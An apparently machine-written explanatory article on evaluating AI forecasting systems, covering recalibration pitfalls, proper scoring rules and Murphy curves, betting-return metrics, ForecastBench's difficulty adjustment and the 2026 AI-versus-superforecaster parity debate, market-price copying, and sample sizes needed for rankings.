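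Errors can cancel across time as well as across fields, so a field could look well calibrated because errors on near events offset errors on distant ones. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, calibration varied with the time left until a contract resolved, the field, the combination of the two, and the size of trades. Together these explained 87.3% of the variation in calibration.

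Checking each field separately requires a lot of data. A benchmark with 500 resolved questions in 12 fields has about 42 per field. If all the forecasts were 70%, a gap of 15 points in one field would be only about twice its standard error. Even if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated in every field, at least one field would have a gap that large by chance about a third of the time.

### Separate corrections for each source

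One compromise is to fit a shared correction and let it vary a little between groups of questions. Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried this on an AI forecaster that searches the web and keeps a running summary of the evidence. He added a separate constant to Platt scaling for each source of questions, such as Polymarket or a stock-price database, and used regularization, a penalty on large values, to keep these constants small.

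In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, both versions improved the Brier Index, on which higher is better:

| Correction | Gain with the crowd's forecast in the prompt | Gain without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Platt scaling | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Platt scaling with a constant for each source | 0.98 | 1.80 |

The separate constants added about 0.3 points, which is a change of roughly 0.002 in the Brier score at the scores this system reaches. Kevin Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain from recalibration with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model in his main results.

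Sources may also be the wrong groups. Polymarket has questions about both wars and elections, so a single constant for Polymarket can't correct opposite errors in the two fields. A constant for each source can also add information that the forecaster lacked, as in the example with two fields, so a fair comparison needs a baseline that uses each source's base rate. For questions drawn from data series, Kevin Murphy included a baseline based on how often each source's questions of a given type had resolved yes. It had a Brier Index of 58.3, compared with 62.7 for his recalibrated forecaster (p < 0.001 for the difference), so the sources' base rates alone can't explain that result.

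### Fitting on the test questions

A correction looks better than it is when the developer scores it on the questions used to fit it. Suppose the random forecaster now assigns 20 different probabilities, each to ten questions, again with a base rate of 40%. The developer replaces each probability with the observed frequency among its ten questions. These frequencies differ only by chance, but on the same 200 questions the corrected forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.216, which appears to beat the constant forecast's 0.24. On new questions, their expected score would be 0.264, which is worse than the constant forecast's.

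The gap grows with the number of values the developer estimates. With Platt scaling, the developer estimates two instead of 20, so the expected score in the same example would be only about 0.002 too good on the old questions and 0.002 worse than 0.24 on the new ones. A large improvement from Platt scaling on several hundred questions is unlikely to come from overfitting, but the same improvement from a step function might.

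Developers usually guard against this with cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the correction on part of the data and scoring it on the rest. This fails if the two parts contain near-copies of the same case. ForecastBench can ask the same question on different dates, and Kevin Murphy's 400 test cases, from two dates two weeks apart, contain 355 distinct questions. His 200 questions from data series also produced 591 outcomes, because each could resolve after 7, 30 and 90 days. A share price that is above its starting value after 30 days is more likely to be above it after 90.

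Suppose each group of ten forecasts covers only five questions, each asked on two dates and given the same random probability both times. The developer leaves out one forecast at a time and predicts its outcome from the other nine, which include a copy of the same question with the same outcome. This gives an expected Brier score of 0.237, slightly better than always forecasting the base rate. On new questions, the correction would score 0.288. The developer can avoid this misleading result by leaving out all copies of a question together.

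A published margin of error may not include the uncertainty from fitting the correction. The significance tests in Kevin Murphy's comparison with his baseline treat the fitted correction as fixed. They account for chance in which questions were tested, but not for how a different sample would have changed the correction.

### New kinds of questions

A correction may fail on different questions even if it was tested honestly. The AIA Forecaster lost about half of its gain this way. Spiess and colleagues found a much larger loss when they applied a correction fitted on single-line code completion to writing whole functions. The average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28, which means the Brier score was more than twice that of always forecasting the base rate, and the ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. Different base rates may be one reason, since about a third of GPT-3.5's single lines passed their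 tests, compared with about two thirds of its functions. Applying a correction fitted on one set of function-writing problems to another set lowered the skill score only from 0.14 to 0.12.

The data used to recalibrate AI forecasters often comes mostly from questions that resolve soon, while users may care more about rare or distant events. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 turns a 1% forecast into 0.035%, or about 1 in 2,900. If such events happen 1% of the time, this worsens the Brier score by less than 0.0001, which no benchmark would detect. But an insurer using the recalibrated forecast would charge about a twenty-ninth of the right premium.

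The log score is more sensitive to this error, but it can reveal it only if some of the events happen. Among 300 independent questions with a true probability of 1%, there is a 5% chance that none of the events happens. A simple check is to add up the probabilities of all the forecasts below, say, 5%, and compare the total with the number of those events that happened. For 300 forecasts of 0.035%, the expected number is about 0.1, so two events would be strong evidence against the correction.

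The evidence on small probabilities is mixed. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions and found them fairly well calibrated below 10%, but overconfident about likely events. On KalshiBench, however, events that Claude Opus 4.5 put at around 5% happened far more often. If Lu's pattern holds, a correction that treats both ends of the scale alike would improve the high forecasts but make the low ones worse. Temperature scaling that lowers 90% to 80%, for example, also raises 5% to 13.5%. Platt scaling adds a constant that can avoid most of this distortion, provided the data include enough unlikely events to estimate the constant.

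Yes-or-no questions can miss errors about extreme outcomes. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, examined forecasts of quantities whose growth accelerates but may suddenly change course, such as cases in an epidemic. More capable models put the upper end of their forecasts too high because they extended the growth too aggressively, while the lower end stayed in place. The pattern appeared in simulated epidemics and in real data on COVID-19, measles, housing markets and hyperinflation. Scores based on a single conventional threshold did not show it. A correction fitted on questions with such thresholds would be based on data that don't reveal these errors, so a developer would need to ask about extreme thresholds too, or score the whole range of forecast values.

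Forecasters often have no record at all on distant events. Questions from ForecastBench's data series can have up to eight horizons, but Kevin Murphy could score only the 7-, 30- and 90-day ones. Older human forecasts don't make up for this. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined past forecasts of ten years or more and found many too imprecise to judge. The *PNAS* study is more encouraging, because the crowds were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's term. According to NEWSru.co.il, their later gains in accuracy came mostly from better discrimination. But a contract a quarter of the way through may be only weeks from resolving, so the study is weak evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

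Unfamiliar types of question cause a similar problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well this carries over to other types. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. The systems seemed to misunderstand what such questions ask, and a correction fitted on ordinary questions can't fix that misunderstanding.

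Alexander also reports that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. One in twenty events given 5% should happen, so a single surprise is compatible with good calibration, but a series of misses in the same direction is not. Scaling by √3 would have lowered the forecast to 0.6% and worsened its log score from 3.0 to 5.1.

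### Scoring a system with its correction

Developers can reply that the correction is part of the system, and that evaluators should score the corrected probabilities because users see only those. Weather services also correct their models' output before publishing it, as in the rain forecasts for Niamey. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that learned recalibration can work better than training a model specifically for forecasting. Leaving recalibration out of the evaluation would therefore penalize developers for choosing an effective method.

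This reply is right about comparisons between finished systems. On new questions, a proper score also limits how far a correction can mislead, since the random forecaster can't beat the base rate unless the correction adds information of its own. But a finished system's score doesn't show where an improvement came from or whether it will last when the questions change, so a developer who makes claims about either needs to publish more than that score.

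The developer should report scores for the original and corrected forecasts on the same questions, together with UNC and either RES or the AUC. Readers can then tell whether the system got better at separating events that happen from those that don't, or only at stating probabilities. The developer should also describe the correction, including how many parameters were fitted, on which questions and dates, and whether any of those questions reappear in the test. If the correction uses a question's topic or source, the baseline should have the same information.

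Results by field and time horizon should include the number of questions in each group, because without it nobody can tell a real bias from chance. For small probabilities, the expected and actual numbers of events are more useful than an average score. If a developer's test has no questions that take longer than 90 days to resolve, the developer should say so and either leave longer-term forecasts uncorrected or label their correction as untested.

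The survey also recommends comparing the full system with a language model used alone and with ordinary statistical methods. To measure what the language model contributes, it recommends removing or replacing that model while keeping the rest of the system fixed.

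## How does the choice of metric change which system ranks first?

Recalibration can reorder systems by changing their forecasts, as when B overtook C, or when √3 scaling put the AIA Forecaster ahead of the superforecasters. Switching metrics can also reorder systems while their forecasts stay the same, even if both metrics are proper scores.

### Murphy curves

The ranking of D and E, the two delivery forecasters from an earlier example, depends on the metric. D has the better Brier score and suits the furniture shop, whose threshold is 50%, while E has the better log score and suits the hospital supplier, whose threshold is 5%.

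A Murphy curve shows a forecaster's average loss at every threshold θ between 0 and 1. A false alarm costs 2θ and a missed event 2(1 − θ), in the same proportion as before. These are some points on the curves for D and E:

| Threshold | D | E | D, recalibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
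| 50% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The curves for D and E cross at 10%. E has the lower loss for thresholds between 2% and 10%, and D has the lower loss between 10% and 60%. Below 2% and above 60%, both lead to the same decisions.

Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that every proper score is a weighted sum of the heights of this curve. The Brier score weights all heights equally, so it is the area under the curve, which is 0.125 for D and 0.141 for E. The log score gives E's advantage below 10% more weight, enough to put E first. The height at 50% is the share of wrong answers when every forecast above 50% counts as a yes and every forecast below it as a no.

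One forecaster therefore does at least as well as another under every proper score only if its curve is never higher than the other's. If its curve is higher at some threshold, a score with enough weight there will rank the other forecaster first. After recalibration, D's curve is never higher than E's, so no proper score ranks E above D, and no user would do worse by switching from E to D.

### Three graphs for three qualities

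A Murphy curve doesn't show why a forecaster does badly. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore recommend drawing it beside a reliability curve, which shows only calibration, and an ROC curve, the graph behind the AUC, which shows only discrimination. They draw the ROC curve from recalibrated forecasts, so that miscalibration can't affect it. The four solar-flare forecasts in their comparison show how much the order depends on the quality measured:

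| Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US (NOAA) | 0.144 | 0.449 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Belgian | 0.172 | 0.515 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Korean | 0.184 | infinite | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Dublin | 0.193 | 0.587 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The Korean forecast is second on calibration, third on the Brier score, and last on discrimination and the log score. Its Murphy curve crosses Dublin's. Dublin has the lower loss for thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean forecast does above 50%. The US forecast comes first in every column, and its curve lies below the Korean one at every threshold, so the choice of metric doesn't change the order of those two.

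Dimitriadis and colleagues advise against using the AUC as an overall measure of quality. They cite a 2016 example by Byrne in which deliberately wrong probabilities have a higher expected AUC than the true ones.

Developers also have to choose a score when they use one as a training reward. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), researchers trained versions of a language model on different proper scores and tested them on 965 new questions. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and AUC, and the version trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest ECE, so which one ranks first depends on the metric. The significance tests published with these results compare each version's Brier score with the original model's, so they don't show whether the differences between these two versions are statistically significant. The versions also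 generated different amounts of text during training, which may account for some of the differences.

### Betting returns

Forecasts on prediction-market questions can also be scored by the money someone would make by betting according to them. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares this metric with the Brier score and the ECE on Prophet Arena, a benchmark built from Kalshi markets. All the models received the same news and market prices for 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports. For each market, a simulated bettor spent one dollar on "yes" if the model's probability was above the price, and on "no" if it was below.

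| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Money back per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.88 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |

Among these older models, GPT-5 ranks first on the Brier score and on returns, while Claude Sonnet 4 ranks first on the ECE. This difference in ranking is probably meaningless, because the three lowest ECEs are within 0.002 of one another. Most of the differences in returns are also within the margin of error. The metrics disagree more clearly on the market price, which has the second-best Brier score but the worst ECE of the six. Ranking by ECE puts it behind Llama-4-Scout, whose Brier score is far worse.

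No model broke even. Yang and colleagues write that the leading models consistently beat the market baseline on returns, but in their table only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did. The baseline is also an odd comparison for returns, because a forecaster that always agrees with the price has no reason to bet. The betting rule, as they state it, breaks ties by buying "yes", so the baseline's $0.90 is roughly what someone would get back from buying "yes" in every market.

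A forecast can have a better expected Brier score than another and still lose money. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an event has a 60% chance of happening and the market prices it at 50 cents. One forecaster predicts 45% and another predicts 90%. The 45% forecast is closer to the true probability and has the better expected Brier score, 0.26 against 0.33. But it is below the market price, so a bettor who follows it buys "no" and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while a bettor who follows the 90% forecast buys "yes" and gains 10 cents. Under this betting rule, the average profit depends only on which side of the price the forecast falls, so a forecast of 51% would have earned as much as 90%.

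The result also depends on how much the bettor stakes. Yang and colleagues show that a cautious bettor, who wants to maximize the average logarithm of wealth, should split each dollar between "yes" and "no" in the proportions p and 1 − p. If the price of "yes" is q, each dollar then becomes

p/q if the event happens

(1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't

The logarithm of this amount is the market's log score minus the forecaster's. Ranking forecasters by this bettor's average growth therefore gives the same order as ranking them by log score, provided they answer the same questions. In the example, the cautious bettor loses with both forecasts, but loses much more with 90% (0.29 per bet in log wealth) than with 45% (0.03). So the order reverses when the bettor changes the stakes.

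In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) object to ranking AI forecasters by profit because profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. They cite a trial by Zhang and colleagues in which six models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, but the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. A gap that large suggests that profit depended on much more than the models' forecasting accuracy.

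The ranking also depends on when the forecasts are made. On Prophet Arena, several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when they forecast long before an event, but the market overtook them as the event approached because prices reflected breaking news faster. Yang and colleagues left out all forecasts made in the last three hours. A benchmark that collected only last-minute forecasts would have ranked the market first.

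### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

Systems enter a multi-year benchmark at different times and answer different questions, so a plain Brier score favors those that received easier questions. ForecastBench therefore uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes this score as giving smaller penalties for errors on hard questions and less credit for success on easy ones.

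For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the main leaderboard measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price. Suppose one system has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions where the price scored 0.05, and another has 0.14 on questions where the price scored 0.15. The first system has the better Brier score, but adjusting for difficulty ranks the second first, because it did 0.01 better than the market while the first did 0.05 worse.

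For questions generated from public data series, which have no market price, a statistical model treats each squared error as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect and estimates both together. Forecasters that answered no questions in common, such as GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, can then be compared through others that share questions with each of them. The comparison gets weaker as more intermediate forecasters are needed to link them.

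Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis posted on a forum in August, reports how well this method did in a simulation by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's ordering of the forecasters and their true skill:

| Method | Correlation with true skill |
| --- | --- |
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
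| Peer score (comparison with others on the same question) | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

The plain score does badly here because forecasters answer different questions. If they all answered the same ones, subtracting the market's score from everyone's would not change the ranking, as *Beyond Brier* points out, because every forecaster's score on a given question would change by the same amount.

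The adjustment favours forecasters who happened to get hard questions. It subtracts the market's whole squared error on each question, but Dominus estimates that when that error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.07. The effect on the superforecasters is negligible. Correcting for their mix of questions would change their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, where a negative number means that they beat the market.

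ForecastBench then converts the averaged scores to the Brier Index, on which higher is better. The conversion leaves the ranking unchanged, but Kučinskas and colleagues report that it changed the projected date at which AI systems would match superforecasters. Extending past progress in a straight line gave March 2027 on the Brier score and May 2027 on the Brier Index, because progress that is linear on one scale is curved on the other.

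The published index can also change when nobody's forecasts have. On the 57 resolved market questions from their round, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, which gives the difference of −0.0173. ForecastBench adds this difference to the market's average score over the whole pool of questions, then converts the sum to the index. Dominus calculates that the pool average rose by 37% between April and August 2026 as harder questions resolved, so the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable, even for the same system.

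### The parity claim of July 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. The best system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute tested each system against the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

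None of these is close to the usual limit of 0.05, so the test can't rule out equal accuracy. This doesn't show that accuracy is equal, since a test with few questions can also miss a real gap. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, because many of the confidence intervals overlap.

Systems also rank differently on data-series and market questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only data-series questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first named AI entry to rank above them, and an anonymous entry also did. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgment about one-off events, while data-series questions reward looking up figures and working out base rates. The overall score gives the two kinds equal weight,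 so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions count as much as their 521 resolved data-series questions.

Three months earlier, Good Judgment had complained in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that people were citing the preliminary leaderboard as evidence of parity. At the time, superforecasters still ranked first overall on the full leaderboard and led the nearest AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its figures were correct.

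*Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the July announcement, raises several further objections. One is that the human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates. They normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and experiments in the Good Judgment Project found that teams beat individuals. The objection is sound, but it affects how to interpret the comparison, not whether the institute calculated it correctly. ForecastBench compares AI systems with the median forecast of individual superforecasters on one occasion, and a team that could discuss and update its forecasts might well have done better.

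Good Judgment also challenges the choice of questions. Two of the institute's example market questions asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can rely largely on a database for both, which weakens the claim that market questions test judgment.

The company's other evidence is less convincing. It cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, and adds that superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut in September 2025 while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a correct forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.006 on the Brier score, and a miss would have been penalised far more heavily. Good Judgment also quotes Metaculus as saying that professionals beat language models "by a large margin", which was true of most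 earlier tournaments but not of those in 2026.

### The score for copying the market

The most serious objection is that AI systems may copy the market. ForecastBench's main leaderboard gives its own models the current market forecast in the prompt. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices shown. It gave exactly the market's number on 26 of 122 questions and typically deviated by half a percentage point. This was enough to rank it first among the language models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

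Dominus calculated what a forecaster that only copied prices would score. The price shown in the prompt is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. On 11 August 2026, submitting that price unchanged would have earned a Brier Index of 70.93, and submitting the price from the due date would have earned 72.26.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
| --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
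| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The models in the first two rows answered the same questions in pairs of runs that differed only in whether the prompt included the price. Including it improved 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points, which is far more than the difference between the leading systems. Even with the price, these models would have done better by submitting it unchanged. Comparing a model from the first row with one from the second would mostly measure the effect of the prompt.

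Dominus then tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. With so many tests, some entries would appear to beat the market by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 5%. After the correction, no entry beat the market and 442 did worse.

These tests used adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the due date, so Dominus isn't quite right to describe the benchmark as the price that forecasters were shown. On the questions where both prices are known, the due-date price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the price in the prompt. The tests therefore set a higher bar, and some entries may have beaten the price they were shown. Of 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 69 scored above 70.93, though that count isn't adjusted for luck. The later price is still a fair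 standard for systems with web access, which could look it up before submitting.

Without the correction, only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the due-date price. Dominus argues that they don't need the correction because others had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters. But the institute named Cassi because it was already leading on market questions, and many of those questions are probably in the August data too. Luck could therefore have contributed to both its selection and its p-value.

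Copying the market price can't by itself explain Cassi's score, which is 4 to 6 points higher than copying would get. Cassi may still start from the price and make small improvements. The superforecasters could do the same, because their questions also showed the market price. One of them wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right".

### FutureEval

Metaculus avoids some of these problems in its FutureEval tournaments. Professionals and bots answer the same questions during the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Instead of an adjusted Brier score, Metaculus uses a relative log score. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is

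100 × log(probability the bots gave the outcome / probability the professionals gave it)

Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson gives the results since 2024:

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for professionals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | no |
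| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

If all the questions were yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically assigned the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 would mean a difference of about a quarter of one percent. The summer gap has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so there is almost no evidence that either team was better. The small improvement since spring could also easily be chance (p = 0.784). The method of choosing the bot team has changed since 2024, but not enough to explain a jump from −20 to about −1.

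Counting wins would favor the professionals more than averaging scores does. In Metaculus's analysis of the spring tournament, the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins were often larger, so the average scores were nearly even. If the questions were independent and there were no ties, a split of 64 to 36 would be statistically significant. However, a count of wins isn't a proper score. If one forecaster correctly says 90%, a rival who says 91% will win nine times out of ten despite having the worse forecast.

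Comparing individuals also favours the professionals. In spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and in summer four did. The ten best bots do much better as a team than individually. Adding weaker bots removes this advantage. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals.

Metaculus ranks individuals by the sum of their scores, not the average, to encourage them to answer more questions and to limit the effect of luck. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot that answered 71 of the 99 shared questions in spring, came 15th by total score, but its average was higher than those of six of the ten professionals. Another bot, futuresearch, answered only 51 of 297 questions and came 41st among the bots, although its average would have put it in the top five.

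The same rank can look strong or weak depending on which competitors are counted. In spring 2026, Metaculus entered a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots. The bot ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is in the bottom half.

ForecastBench and FutureEval use different scores, questions and human benchmarks, and both found a very small gap between the best AI forecasters and expert humans in 2026. Their agreement is better evidence that the gap is small than either result alone. Neither benchmark has enough questions to show who is ahead.

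### How many questions a ranking needs

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many questions it takes to show that a forecaster is better than the market. They define its edge as the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's. In Murphy's terms, when both answer the same questions,

edge = (forecaster's RES − market's RES) + (market's REL − forecaster's REL)

If the market is well calibrated, as large markets often are, nearly all of the edge has to come from better discrimination. Suppose the event's true chance is q, the forecast is p and the price is b. On one question, the variance of the difference between the two scores is

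4q(1 − q)(p − b)²

A forecaster that stays close to the price therefore produces little noise but also has little room for an edge. For an 80% chance of detecting a real edge at the 5% significance level (one-sided), the number of independent questions must be at least

6.18 × 4q(1 − q)(p − b)² / edge²

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that events are as uncertain as possible (q = 50%) and that the forecast typically differs from the price by 15 percentage points. The third column below instead assumes that the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, so its edge is the average of (p − b)².

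| Edge over the market | Questions, with a fixed 15-point difference | Questions, if the forecaster is exactly right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 56 | 124 |
| 0.03 | 155 | 206 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 309 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 618 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 1,236 |

Under both assumptions, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes 300 to 350 questions, but the estimates differ for smaller edges. A forecaster that differs from the price by 15 points but gains only 0.005 is wrong in many of its disagreements, and those errors make its small edge hard to detect. Most systems probably need a number of questions between the two columns, or more than either column if many questions depend on the same election or war.

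*Foresight Arena* also contains a leaderboard that names well-known models, but the names are placeholders and the results are simulated, so the scores should not be cited as measurements. In the simulation, three forecasters had edges between 0.003 and 0.005 after about 350 questions, and none of these edges was statistically significant.

The gaps at the top of the leaderboards are smaller than these benchmarks can detect. In the spring FutureEval tournament, scores varied so much between questions that detecting a real lead of 1.25 points with the same reliability would take about 1,300 questions instead of 99. At that level of variation, detecting a lead of 0.26 points would take about 30,000.

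On ForecastBench's market questions, Cassi's adjusted score is 0.0047 better than the superforecasters'. The confidence intervals that Dominus reports imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference. The superforecasters have 57 resolved questions, and a test could reliably detect a gap that small only if both they and Cassi had more than 40 times as many as they do now.
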